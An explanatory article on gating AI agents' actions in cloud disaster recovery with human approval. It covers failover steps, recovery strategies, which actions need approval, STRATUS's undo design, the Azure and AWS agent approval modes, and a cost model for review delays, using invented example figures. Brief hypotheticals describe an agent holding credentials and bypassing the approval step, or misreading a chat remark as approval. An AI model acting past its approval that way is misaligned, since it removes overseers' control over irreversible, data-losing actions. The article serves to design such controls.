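# Human approval of AI agents' actions in cloud disaster recovery

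## Cloud disaster recovery, AI agents and the orchestrator

Disaster recovery means restoring a service and its data after an event stops the service from working where it normally runs. In the cloud, a service runs in a region, a geographically separate group of a provider's data centres, and recovery often means moving the service from a failed region to a standby in another. Engineers call this move a failover and the return move a failback. An AI agent (a system that uses a language model to investigate, choose actions and call tools to carry them out) can diagnose a fault and propose a failover within minutes, but it can be wrong, and a mistaken failover can lose data or lengthen the outage. Human approval requires a person to accept the agent's proposal before it is carried out.

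Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), defines a disaster as any event that keeps a system from doing its job for the business in its usual location. It lists causes such as earthquakes, power failures and configuration mistakes by the customer's own staff. Many such events affect only one building, so AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and networking. A service spread over several zones can survive the loss of one.

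Whole regions do fail, though. In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's United Arab Emirates region and damaged a site in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) listed two payments firms and several large banks among the businesses that reported disruption. AWS advised its Bahrain customers to move, and most did before a second zone there failed in April and the region became unavailable, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. By September AWS had exhausted every option for restoring the data of those who had not moved, and Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the loss was permanent.

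Customers in Bahrain had weeks to decide, but most recovery plans allow far less time. Organisations express their limits in two figures. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable delay between the interruption of a service and its restoration. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most data, measured in time, that the organisation accepts losing. With an RPO of one minute, it accepts losing at most the last minute of records before the failure. Both figures are targets, and whether a system can meet them depends on what the organisation has built and paid for beforehand.

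### The four recovery strategies

AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* (2022) describes four strategies for recovery across regions, in rising order of cost and complexity. The table lists its figures for data loss and recovery time, with cost ratings from AWS's *Defining your DR strategy*.

| Strategy | What the recovery region holds before the disaster | RPO | RTO | Cost |
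|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Copies of the data; no running service | Hours | 24 hours or less | Low |
| Pilot light | A live copy of the database; application servers off or not yet created | Minutes | Tens of minutes | Medium |
| Warm standby | A complete, working copy of the service at reduced size | Seconds | Minutes | High |
| Active/active | A full copy that already serves customers | Near zero | Potentially zero | Highest |

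People often confuse pilot light with warm standby. A warm standby can serve a limited number of customer requests immediately, while a pilot light can't serve any until someone switches on the servers. Active/active has no failover in the ordinary sense, because both regions already handle traffic and, if one fails, the other takes all of it. It still needs backups, because replication also copies mistaken deletions.

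The figures in the table are only rough guides. *Defining your DR strategy* gives an RPO of tens of minutes for pilot light and minutes for warm standby, several times longer than the table does. An organisation with a tight RPO has to measure how far its own standby lags behind, because the lag can't be inferred from the type of strategy alone.

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a payments service runs in region A and has a warm standby in region B. The company has set an RTO of 30 minutes and an RPO of 1 minute. Each minute of outage costs it $5,000, so an outage lasting the full RTO costs $150,000. The database in region B normally runs 20 seconds behind the one in region A.

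### One failover, step by step

Suppose that region A fails. The recovery then goes through eight steps.

1. Detect. Monitoring software registers that payments are failing. AWS recommends "deep" health checks, which exercise something customers actually use (a test payment, say), over checks that only establish that a server responds.
2. Diagnose. The cause may be the whole region, one zone, a network link or last night's software release. Only some of these are reasons to leave region A. If the company installed the faulty release in both regions, the service will fail in region B as well.
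3. Decide. A person or a preset rule declares a disaster and selects a recovery workflow.
4. Add capacity. The standby in region B is too small for the full load, so it needs more servers. The provider's quotas for that region have to be high enough to allow them.
5. Fence region A. Fencing means stopping the old location from accepting writes, that is, new or changed records. If region A is unreachable, no command will get through to its database, and the company has to fence from outside, for instance by cutting the routes through which applications reach it.
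6. Promote the standby database. Until now the database in region B has only received copies. Promotion makes it the primary, the one that accepts writes. AWS gives less than a minute for this on its Aurora global database and a few minutes, including a restart, on its other managed relational databases.
7. Redirect traffic. A change to routing or to the internet's address system sends customers to region B. Some will keep trying the old address for a while, because their software has stored it.
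8. Verify. Engineers or automated tests make payments, check the records and watch whether region B is coping.

The order of the steps matters in two places. The standby needs enough capacity before traffic is redirected to it, or the full load will overwhelm it. The old primary database has to be fenced off before the standby database is promoted, or both will accept payments at once.

The RTO is measured from the interruption, so detection, notification, escalation and the declaration of a disaster all count against the payments company's 30 minutes. The decision to switch to a standby is also hard on the people who make it. Van der Merwe (2026), in *On building scalable control planes*, recalls a standby database at AWS that ideally ran only milliseconds behind its primary. His colleagues could limit an outage to seconds by switching to it, but this still meant waking engineers at three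 in the morning to decide with incomplete information. He preferred an architecture that doesn't require anyone to make that decision, and describes a newer AWS database that survives the loss of a zone in this way. An organisation with a single primary region and a standby still faces the decision, and can choose only who makes it and on what information.

Failback comes later and can be slow. The database in region B now holds the current data, so region A has to catch up before it can take over again. This often involves deleting the old primary and building a new copy. Some organisations instead keep the service in region B and make region A the standby.

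### How copies lose writes and diverge

The 20-second delay in the example comes from asynchronous replication. Region A stores a payment, confirms it to the customer, and only then sends a copy to region B. If region A fails at noon, region B has no record of the payments from the previous 20 seconds, even though customers have receipts for them. AWS's *Using switchover or failover in Amazon Aurora Global Database* gives this lag as the usual cause of data loss in a failover. One version of the product lets the operator cap the loss, though the cap may affect transaction processing on the primary.

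The payments company has 40 seconds to spare within its RPO as long as the delay stays at 20 seconds, but delays grow under load. The margin also depends on how region A fails. If the region stops completely, the loss stays at 20 seconds however long the decision takes, and waiting only adds downtime. If region A keeps taking payments while its link to region B is down, the potential loss grows by a second every second. After 40 seconds, a failover that abandoned region A's latest records would exceed the RPO.

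A worse problem can arise when both copies accept writes, because each then holds records that the other lacks. AWS's *Performing disaster recovery Amazon Neptune* calls this "split-brain". GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a case in which maintenance work cut the connection between the software-hosting company's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. Automated failover software promoted databases on the West Coast, and applications began writing there. The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast. By the time engineers were planning a repair, the West Coast databases had taken new writes for nearly 40 minutes. The engineers could not return to the East Coast databases without discarding those new writes, or stay on the West Coast without deciding what to do about the writes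 held only in the East.

Little data was stranded, and one of the busiest database clusters had 954 such writes. GitHub prioritized protecting the data over recovering quickly, restored databases from backups, and ran a degraded service for 24 hours and 11 minutes. During the recovery, some copies fell hours behind, and the lag grew as daytime traffic arrived. GitHub lost no user data, although staff were still reconciling some records by hand when it published the analysis.

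In a payments service, the same kind of split could let a customer spend one balance twice, once in each region. Fencing prevents that, but it doesn't help with payments that region A had stored but not yet copied, and somebody has to reconcile those when region A returns.

### Control plane and data plane

Cloud providers divide most services into a control plane, the set of interfaces that configure the service, and a data plane, which does the service's running work. In the examples from AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, launching a virtual server or creating a storage container uses the control plane, while the running server and reading a file from the container belong to the data plane.

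A control plane is more likely to fail than a data plane because it does more. It has to find a machine with room, attach storage and networking, issue credentials and record the result, and any of these steps can fail. AWS also designs its data planes to keep working from their existing state when the control plane fails. AWS's *Static stability* explains that servers already running then stay up, even if nobody can start a new one. The Bahrain failure was more severe. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from a company that runs customers' databases on AWS, describes workloads there that nobody could modify, move to another region or restore from backup.

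AWS therefore advises customers to use only data plane operations in a failover. The payments company cannot fully follow this advice without paying for a full-size standby all year, because adding servers in region B is a control plane action. Redirecting traffic can involve either plane. With AWS's routing service, an operator can flip a switch prepared in advance, which is a data plane operation, or change the share of traffic assigned to each region, which needs the control plane. Two workflows can thus have the same effect on customers but differ in how likely they are to work during an outage.

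### Agent, orchestrator and executor

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with memory, planning and access to tools such as database queries, and with limits on what it may do. In disaster recovery, an agent can help diagnose a failure by reading alerts, logs and recent changes and testing competing explanations. It can then choose whether to restart the service in region A, shift it to another zone there, or fail over to region B, using workflows that engineers have already written and rehearsed. It can also coordinate the work when services depend on one another and have to move in the right order.

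The agent mostly contributes to the first three steps in the list above. The rest can remain ordinary scripts, so the agent does not need to invent the commands. Well before agents arrived, AWS advised customers to automate every step of a failover but have a person start it, because an unnecessary failover causes downtime and data loss.

The work of recovery can be divided among three roles. The agent investigates and proposes actions. The orchestrator is software that holds the recovery workflow, decides which step may run next and records what ran. The executor is conventional code that holds the credentials and changes the cloud system. An approval step is a point in the workflow where the orchestrator stops until an authorised person, the approver, approves, changes or rejects the next action.

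In the payments example, the agent concludes that region A has lost its storage and proposes a failover. The orchestrator loads the failover workflow and halts at the approval step. Once the approver agrees, the orchestrator releases the next action, and the executor carries it out with credentials that the agent never had. If the agent held those credentials, it could promote the database in region B directly, and the approval step would work only if the agent chose to wait for it.

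"Orchestrator" has two meanings, which causes confusion here. In the older sense, it is a conventional workflow engine, a program that runs steps in a fixed order, pauses where it is coded to, and keeps a record. AWS Step Functions is one example, and AWS's *Aurora states and Step Functions state machines* applies it to database failover. In writing about AI, the word often means something that directs other agents. Liang's "orchestrator layer" divides up tasks, assigns them to agents, ranks their answers and retries what fails. A language model can do this directing itself.

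In a workflow engine, the rule "do not promote the database before an approval is on record" is a condition in code, which the engine evaluates the same way every time. For a language model, the same rule is one piece of text among many. The model may lose track of it, or mistake an engineer's "looks right to me" in a chat channel for an approval. A language model can direct the investigation without weakening the approval step, as long as conventional code controls the workflow. From here on, "orchestrator" means that conventional code unless stated otherwise.

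Conventional code is predictable, but it can still do the wrong thing. GitHub's failover software in 2018 was a conventional program named Orchestrator, and it acted as configured. Its configuration allowed a failover across the country that GitHub's applications could not support. GitHub later planned to change the settings to stop Orchestrator from promoting a database in another region.

### Three forms of human involvement

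A person can approve each action before it runs, watch the actions as they run with the power to stop them, or review them afterwards. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but the terms are loose, and it is more useful to compare the arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. If each action needs approval, nothing runs, and the payments company loses $5,000 for every minute it waits. If the person is only watching, the action goes ahead, and if the review comes later, the action has already finished.

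A supervisor's power to stop an action is useful only if there is time to use it. If promotion takes less than a minute, a supervisor who opens the alert after two minutes finds a new primary database already taking payments. Stopping the workflow then does not restore the old state, and going back gets harder with each new payment, as GitHub's engineers found. Later review cannot recover payments lost in the failover, but it can improve the next recovery, and it may be enough for an agent that has only read logs.

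## Choosing which recovery actions need human approval

The actions in a recovery workflow carry very different risks. Reading a log file changes nothing, but promoting the wrong database can permanently lose payments. If a person had to approve both, the payments company would spend outage minutes, which cost $5,000 each, reviewing harmless actions. Without any human approval, it would rely on the agent's judgment for a step it can't undo. The company therefore has to sort its actions before an outage and write the result into policy rules, which are machine-checked conditions that allow an action, forbid it or send it to an approver.

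Published guidance mostly agrees on the criteria. *When should a DevOps agent act without human approval* lists four: whether the action is reversible, how many users and systems it affects (its "blast radius"), how good the agent's signals are, and how urgent the problem is. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* uses reversibility, blast radius, and the regulatory context. Disaster recovery needs a separate criterion for data loss, because a company can reverse a change to its servers and still be missing records.

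### Four questions for each action

1. Can the company undo it? An undo counts only if engineers have tested it and it works fast enough to help. Without one, the action goes to an approver.
2. Can it lose data? This includes records that the action destroys and records that it strands on a database the company is leaving. If it can, the action goes to an approver.
3. How many services does it touch? An action that affects more than one service, or more than a set share of capacity, goes to an approver.
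4. How strong is the evidence for it? The company lists in advance the signs that justify the action. If the orchestrator finds them all, the action may run. If any are missing or conflict, it goes to an approver.

Engineers can answer the first three questions months before an outage. The fourth depends on the outage, so the orchestrator has to check it each time. The table applies the procedure to the payments service. "Run" means the orchestrator may release the action without human approval if the required evidence is present.

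| Action | Undo | Possible data loss | Services touched | Evidence required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and metrics | Nothing to undo | None | None | None | Run |
| Add servers in region B | Remove them | None | Payments | Region B is healthy; the cost is under a limit | Run |
| Restart one payment server in region A | None needed; the server comes back | None stored; unfinished requests fail | Payments | This server fails its health check and the others pass | Run |
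| Move payments traffic out of one failing zone | Move it back | None | Payments | Errors come from that zone only; the other zones have room | Run |
| Roll back last night's release | Reinstall it | None, unless the release changed the database format | Payments | Errors began just after the release | Run, or approve if the format changed |
| Fence region A | Allow writes again; the refused payments are gone | None stored | Every service that writes to the database | Test payments from several outside locations fail | Approve |
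| Promote region B's lagging database | None once it takes new payments | About 20 seconds of payments | Every service that uses the database | Region A is down; someone has measured the lag | Approve |
| Redirect customers to region B | Route them back; new records stay in region B | Possible if both regions accept writes | Payments and the services that call it | Test payments succeed in region B | Approve |
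| Restore a backup over live data | None without a fresh copy | Everything since the backup | Every service that uses the database | The live data is damaged | Approve |
| Delete the old database in region A | None | Payments that never reached region B | Every service that used it | Staff have reconciled the stranded records | Approve |
| Fail back to region A | Another failover | Possible if region A has not caught up | Every service that moved | Region A is stable and its copy is current | Approve |

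Adding servers is the most useful action in the "run" group. It gives region B more capacity while the approver is still reading the request to promote the database. If the agent has misread the fault, the company pays for some idle machines and then removes them.

The restart row needs a limit because an agent that restarts every server in turn can take the whole service down, even though each restart is permitted and harmless on its own. The orchestrator therefore has to count the actions already run in the incident and apply the third question to the total.

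The procedure is deliberately crude, since one bad answer to any of the four questions requires approval. *When should a DevOps agent act without human approval* points out that restarting every copy of a busy program is riskier than deleting one test resource, although only the deletion can't be undone. Both actions would probably need approval under this procedure. A company can exempt test resources by name, which is safer than letting the agent weigh the factors itself during an outage.

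None of the four questions asks about urgency. The same article accepts urgency as a reason for more autonomy, as when a program will run out of memory within 90 seconds, but warns that teams often use it to excuse autonomy they can't otherwise justify. The harm caused by delay affects how long a review can last, but a promotion loses the same 20 seconds of payments however urgent the recovery is.

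### A shorter rule, and its dependence on confidence

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook on building agents, gives a more compact escalation rule. An agent should refer an action to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a limit. With p for the estimated chance of success and c for the cost, the rule is:

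Escalate if p < p_min, or the action is irreversible, or c > c_max.

Suppose the payments company sets p_min at 90% and c_max at $10,000. The agent proposes to promote the lagging database in region B and estimates a 97% chance of success. The action is irreversible, so the rule sends it to an approver, and would do so even if the estimate were 99.9%.

Now suppose the agent concludes that last night's release caused the problem and proposes rolling it back, with an estimated 95% chance of success. The release did not change the database, so the rollback is reversible. The rollback takes six minutes, and if it fails, the delay to the failover costs the company $30,000. The expected loss is 5% of that, or $1,500. None of the three conditions for escalation is met, so the rollback runs without approval.

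But if the true chance of success was 60%, the expected loss was $12,000. An accurate estimate would have triggered both the confidence condition and the cost condition. The inflated estimate triggered neither, because the company had also used the agent's confidence to calculate the cost. Only the irreversibility condition is independent of the agent's confidence, and only if engineers have labelled the actions themselves, since an agent that misjudges a fault may also misjudge whether its remedy is reversible.

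A company could check the agent's confidence estimates against its record. If the estimates are accurate, about 95% of the proposals rated at 95% should have worked. The company may soon have enough cases to check this for server restarts. Regional failovers, where a mistake would do the most damage, are so rare that it may never have enough, so the estimates are least trustworthy for them.

The fourth question avoids some of this by asking for evidence that conventional code can verify. *When should a DevOps agent act without human approval* suggests signs such as a metric at ten times its normal level, no recent software release, and two earlier incidents with the same pattern. In the rollback example, the agent would still cite errors that began after a release, and it could still be wrong because the storage may have failed at about the same time. But the orchestrator can also require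 storage checks to pass, and a failed check would stop the rollback however confident the agent was.

### How undo changes the sorting

If an action can be reliably undone, it may not need human approval, because the company can reverse the agent's mistakes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system built around this idea, which repairs faults in cloud software without human intervention. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo a failed repair, and a fixed program decides which of them runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

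STRATUS works on Kubernetes, software that runs cloud applications and keeps them matched to a stored description of how they should be. Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the affected resource and puts the action and saved state on a stack. If the repair fails, the undo agent works back through the stack from the latest action, restoring each saved state without any reasoning. STRATUS refuses actions that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when the repair agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves it to a backup volume instead.

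The safety condition, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression, rests on a severity score for the state s of the system:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive, and a total crash has infinite severity. The repair agent records the score, runs a group of at most 20 commands, and measures again. If the score has risen, the undo agent restores the earlier state; otherwise the changes stay. The severity between groups therefore never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the fault. In one example from the paper, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

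The guarantee holds only if the undo restores the old state exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time. In a real outage, engineers and the cloud provider's software may also be changing the system. The guarantee also covers only the states between groups of commands. While the score was 30, customers would have had worse service, even though the other agents never saw that state.

A more serious gap for the payments company is that the score doesn't count lost records unless the company has made them part of a service commitment. Promoting the lagging database would clear the alerts and lower the severity, so the change would pass the test even though 20 seconds of payments would be missing.

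Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures, using 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems and 50.0% of the ITBench problems. The best competing agents using the same model solved 46.2% and 9.2%. The researchers then removed parts of the system and repeated the AIOpsLab problems.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | Average time |
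|---|---|---|
| Complete, with undo and retry | 69.2% | 13.5 minutes |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 20.4 minutes |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 1.2 minutes |

The agent's first plan solved only two of the 13 problems. Letting it try again without undoing its failed attempt solved one more. Undoing failed attempts accounted for most of the improvement, because each new attempt then started from the original fault instead of the state the last repair had left.

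ITBench gives weaker support. In eight of its problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting failed components one at a time, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared on restart. The researchers acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. The ITBench runs also averaged nearly 29 minutes, almost all of the payments company's 30-minute RTO. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that likens the STRATUS condition to a rollback mechanism, notes that the evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. Newer models would probably choose a good plan on the first attempt more often, but they would still need an undo for the times they didn't.

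### Recovery actions without an undo

STRATUS's protection does not cover several actions in a failover. Once region B's database has been promoted and recorded a payment, the company can return to region A's records only by discarding that payment or merging the two sets of records. Restoring a backup over live data destroys any data missing from the backup. Deleting a database together with its backups is permanent, and so is deleting the only key to an encrypted database.

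Other effects reach outside the company's systems. If region B sends a payment instruction to another bank, switching back to region A does not recall it. The company can ask for the money back, but this is a new transaction that the other bank may refuse. Chen and colleagues concede that restoring a saved state may not be enough for interactions with outside systems or for application-specific data.

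Engineers can redesign some of these actions so that less of the work needs approval. They can restore a backup into a new database beside the live one, test it there, and ask for approval only before switching to it. They can disconnect an old database and keep it for a month before anyone deletes it. They can't redesign promotion in this way while the copy lags. Region A could wait for region B to store each payment before confirming it to the customer, which would remove the lag but slow down every payment.

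### What current products allow

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and AWS's DevOps Agent both investigate faults and can change cloud resources, but their approval rules differ a good deal. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an infrastructure change and waits for an administrator of the agent to press Approve or Deny, and an Autonomous mode, in which it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* also describes a ReadOnly mode for agents that never act. In the other modes, the agent can run anything available through Azure's command-line tool.

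The agent's general setting defaults to Review, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. The general setting applies only where a plan has none. An engineer who sees "Review" in the general setting could therefore still have a response plan that restarts production servers without approval, even though Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. The approval requirement also covers only infrastructure operations. In either mode, the agent can send emails and chat messages and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds separate controls.

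AWS has no comparable autonomous setting for changes. Its agent was read-only until 25 August 2026, when AWS added what it calls directed actions. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* says the permissions are for "operator-approved mutations". According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses at such an action and resumes when the service receives an approval or a rejection. Takayama (2026) tested the feature and quotes AWS's guide in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. Every change needs its own approval, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation alone.

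Even with a person's approval, the agent cannot delete databases, servers or storage, or loosen the limits on its own permissions. Nor can it give another resource a set of permissions, which rules out launching a virtual server with permissions attached. If the payments company's servers need such permissions, the executor, not the agent, has to launch them in region B. Takayama also found that the agent could not restore a deleted firewall rule, because that operation was not on AWS's supported list. Replacing a missing network route was on the list, and the agent did so once he had approved the change.

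AWS describes another way to approve a repair, in which a coding tool writes the fix as a proposed change to the company's code, a developer reviews it, and the normal release process installs it. This works better for correcting a faulty configuration than for recovering from a regional outage, because the release process takes time and may depend on the failed region.

Neither product's approval setting sorts actions the way the table does. Azure's setting applies to a whole response plan, so one choice covers both adding servers and promoting a database if the agent has permission for both. The AWS agent needs approval for both. A company that wants to let an agent add servers freely but require approval to promote a database has to write its own policy rules.

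### The dispute over unapproved recovery

Practitioners disagree about how much an agent should do alone. TechTarget's *AI orchestration modernizes approaches to disaster recovery* favors caution. It compares the agent to an engineer with limited privileges, who can prepare a tested recovery option but needs a person to approve any consequential action. It calls the expectation of fully autonomous failover misleading. GitHub's 2018 outage supports this caution, since conventional software promoted the West Coast databases before anyone could judge whether the applications would still work.

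*When should a DevOps agent act without human approval* goes further and lists actions that should always need approval, whatever the agent's record. The list includes anything that affects a production database or could lose data, and every action during a declared major incident, on the ground that mistakes do more damage then. Taken literally, this means the agent would need approval to add servers in region B once the company had declared a disaster. That approval would protect very little, because the servers are easy to remove and hold no records of their own.

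In *Will agentic AI transform enterprise disaster recovery?*, Voicu argues instead for recovery workflows that start and finish by themselves. He works for N2W, which sells cloud backup and recovery software, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. He says tired engineers now press buttons and check connections in the middle of the night, and that software could do this within set policy limits. He accepts that a mistake can cause permanent data loss, and wants proof of correct results and an audit trail before leaders remove the human from the process. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that large cloud systems fail so often that engineers struggle to decide on every repair.

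A large company may need restarts many times a day, so scale is a good reason to automate them. That reason is weak for a regional failover, which the payments company may face once in several years. The STRATUS results don't support automating failover either, because the system achieved them by refusing or replacing actions it could not undo. The results also don't support requiring approval for every action, since an agent limited to reversible repairs solved most of the AIOpsLab problems without any approvals.

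Krafton, the publisher of the video game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, for now uses its agents only to assist people. The agents search for causes and draft reports and recovery instructions, while people carry out the response. In TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Krafton engineer Junghun Kim says that AI can still misjudge an incident, and that the risk is too high if it then takes a critical action that is hard to roll back. The company's average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and its time to detect an incident from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. Kim credits the response system that Krafton built over nine years, "not some sort of AI magic". The figures show that a company can repair ordinary incidents quickly while people still take every critical action, although a regional failover would be a harder test. They don't show how much the agents contributed, or whether letting them act would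 have saved more time.

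## Working out how much time a human review can take

A person has to approve promoting region B's database, and the time they take to find a laptop, read the request and think about it counts towards the payments company's 30-minute RTO. Before an outage, the company has to work out whether a review fits into the 30 minutes, and whether preventing mistakes this way is worth the extra downtime.

### Dividing up the 30 minutes

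The 30 minutes must cover the review and every other stage of the recovery. The table gives the payments company's estimates, in minutes, for three versions of the failover. Like all the figures in the example, they are invented.

| Stage | No review | Review, then all of the execution | Review with preparation alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnose it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
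| Reach an approver | – | 5 | 5 |
| Decide | – | 5 | 5 |
| Execute | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Verify | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 28 | 22 |

A review adds ten minutes if the orchestrator does nothing in the meantime, which leaves two minutes to spare. But six of the ten minutes of execution go on preparation that the company can reverse, mainly adding servers in region B, and its policy rules already allow this without approval. If the orchestrator starts the preparation when it sends the approval request, the servers are ready before the approver answers. Only fencing, promotion and redirection remain, and they take four minutes. The review then lengthens the outage by four minutes instead of ten. In general:

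added delay = time to reach the approver + time to decide − preparation time, or zero if the preparation takes longer than the review.

If it takes 15 minutes to reach an approver, the total rises to 38 minutes when preparation waits for the decision and 32 when it doesn't, so the company misses its 30-minute RTO either way. To meet the RTO, it has to reach an approver within 7 minutes in the first case and 13 in the second.

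Ten minutes may not be enough for the execution. Netflix once needed about 45 minutes, even on a good day, to move its traffic out of a failed region. Ramanujam (2018), in *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat*, attributes about 35 of those minutes to waiting for capacity in the healthy regions. AWS supplied new machines within minutes, but starting and warming up the software on them took much longer. Netflix then began keeping idle servers running on capacity it had already reserved. It could put them to work in about four minutes, which cut the whole failover to seven minutes.

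If the payments company found that its own preparation took 16 minutes instead of six, a ten-minute review done at the same time would not lengthen the outage, which would last 28 minutes either way. Speeding up the preparation would shorten the outage, but once preparation took less than ten minutes, the review would cause a delay.

Netflix also saved time on diagnosis. Its engineers watched how many customers per second successfully started a video. If the number fell in only one region, they could move traffic away without knowing the cause. They left traffic where it was if the number fell in several regions, or if the problem would follow customers to their new region, as an attack on the service would. The payments company could apply the same test to completed payments, but its approver would still need to know more than Netflix's engineers did. Netflix's regions were all already serving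 customers (their number had grown to four by the time of *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* (Lynch, 2025)), and the payments company also has to promote a database that lags behind.

### How long it takes to reach someone

The budget allows five minutes to reach an approver. Measurements published by vendors of on-call alerting software suggest that this is reasonable by day but too short at night.

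PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations* (2021) found that larger customers cut their average time to acknowledge an incident from six minutes to under four over years of using its product. But an acknowledgement may be only a tap on a phone. PagerDuty also counts an incident as critical only if someone acknowledged it within four hours, so the average may leave out alerts that nobody answered.

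*What does good incident management look like?*, by the software company incident.io, measures the time from the first alert to the first message a person writes in the incident's chat channel, which is closer to what an approval needs. Across more than 100,000 incidents, this typically took four to five minutes, with longer times at larger companies and nearly twice as long overnight. If the payments company needs nine minutes to reach someone at night, its failover takes 32 minutes when all preparation waits for the approval and 26 minutes when the two overlap. Without the overlap, the plan would therefore meet the RTO by day but miss it at night.

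Even these figures are too low for planning, because they describe typical incidents and about half take longer. The incident.io analysis recommends tracking the slowest 5% or 10% of responses alongside the median. The payments company should base its time budget on the slowest responses in its own records, which it can collect from ordinary alerts without waiting for a regional failure.

Missed alerts account for part of the slow group. incident.io suggests a benchmark of fewer than 20% of alerts missed by the first person on call. Suppose the payments company only just meets this, and its orchestrator gives each person five minutes to respond before trying the next. One request in five then goes to a second person. If the misses are independent, one in 25 goes to a third, who may not answer until 15 minutes have passed. Alerting two people at once and accepting the first response would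 cut the chance of losing the first five minutes from 20% to 4%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since a phone network failure or a public holiday can make both people miss the alert.

Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response targets of five minutes for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These are agreements between teams, so they don't show how often engineers respond in time. An engineer on a Google podcast describes having to be working at a computer within three minutes of an alert, in a building with terrible phone coverage and Wi-Fi. Fast response also requires enough staff. Google calculates that a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to keep two on call around the clock without overloading them. With two sites in different time zones and at least six engineers at each, nobody has to work nights.

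The person who answers must also have the authority to approve. According to *Availability, Latency, and Cost* (Blohowiak, 2018), failovers at Netflix used to involve vice-presidents but later became routine and usually ended with a short email saying all was well. If the payments company's on-call engineer has to find a director before approving anything, the company has to allow time to reach two people in turn. It can avoid this by giving the engineer the authority in advance.

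### When a review is worth the delay

A review can fit within the RTO and still cost more than it saves. To compare the two, the company needs seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong
- d, the share of wrong proposals that the approver catches
- L, the loss from carrying out a wrong proposal
- c, the cost of each minute of outage
- t, the minutes that the review adds
- f, the share of right proposals that the approver refuses
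- R, the cost of refusing a right proposal

Over many failovers, the approver stops a wrong proposal in a fraction p × d of cases and saves L each time, so the average benefit is p × d × L. The delay costs c × t every time. The approver also turns down a right proposal in a fraction (1 − p) × f of cases, at a cost of R. The review pays for itself if:

p × d × L > c × t + (1 − p) × f × R

Suppose that the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the approver catches 60% of its mistakes, and a wrong failover costs $1 million. Catching those mistakes saves an average of $30,000 per proposal. Suppose also that the approver refuses 2% of correct proposals, and that each refusal costs $150,000, the cost of another half-hour of outage. These refusals cost an average of $2,850 per proposal.

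With preparation running alongside, the review adds four minutes, which cost $20,000 at $5,000 a minute. The total cost is $22,850, so the review saves $7,150 on average. If preparation has to wait, the review adds ten minutes and the total cost is $52,850, far more than the benefit. Setting the two sides equal and solving for t gives the longest delay worth accepting:

t = (p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × R) / c = ($30,000 − $2,850) / $5,000 ≈ 5.4 minutes

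Even an approver who caught every wrong proposal would save only $50,000 on average, which is less than a ten-minute wait costs. With these inputs, the company gains more by overlapping the review with preparation than by finding a better reviewer.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption from the example. The last row also scales the cost of a refusal so that it matches the cost of half an hour of outage.

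| Assumption changed | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 minutes |
| The agent is wrong 2% of the time | 1.8 minutes |
| The agent is wrong 10% of the time | 11.5 minutes |
| The approver catches 30% of mistakes | 2.4 minutes |
| A wrong failover costs $200,000 | 0.6 minutes |
| A wrong failover costs $5 million | 29.4 minutes |
| An outage costs $1 million an hour | 1.2 minutes |

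The last row is realistic for some businesses. PagerDuty (2026) reported that some organisations lose more than $1 million an hour during unplanned disruptions, over three times the payments company's rate.

The company can measure t in drills and estimate c from its accounts. It can't know p precisely because regional failovers are so rare. It doesn't know d either, and the evidence on how many errors reviewers catch needs separate treatment. But it can use the formula to find how often the agent must be wrong for the review to be worthwhile. With a four-minute delay and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold is about 3.8% of proposals. With a ten-minute delay, it is about 8.8%. Engineers may find it easier to judge whether the agent is wrong more than once in 26 proposals, the four-minute threshold, than to estimate its exact error rate.

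The formula also treats d and t as independent, although an approver with one minute to read will probably catch fewer mistakes than one with five. Google warns that stress on call pushes engineers towards quick, habitual reactions. If an outside system has caused the same alert three times in a week, an engineer will be tempted to blame that system the fourth time. The company therefore can't assume that cutting the decision from five minutes to one would save $20,000 and keep the 60% catch rate.

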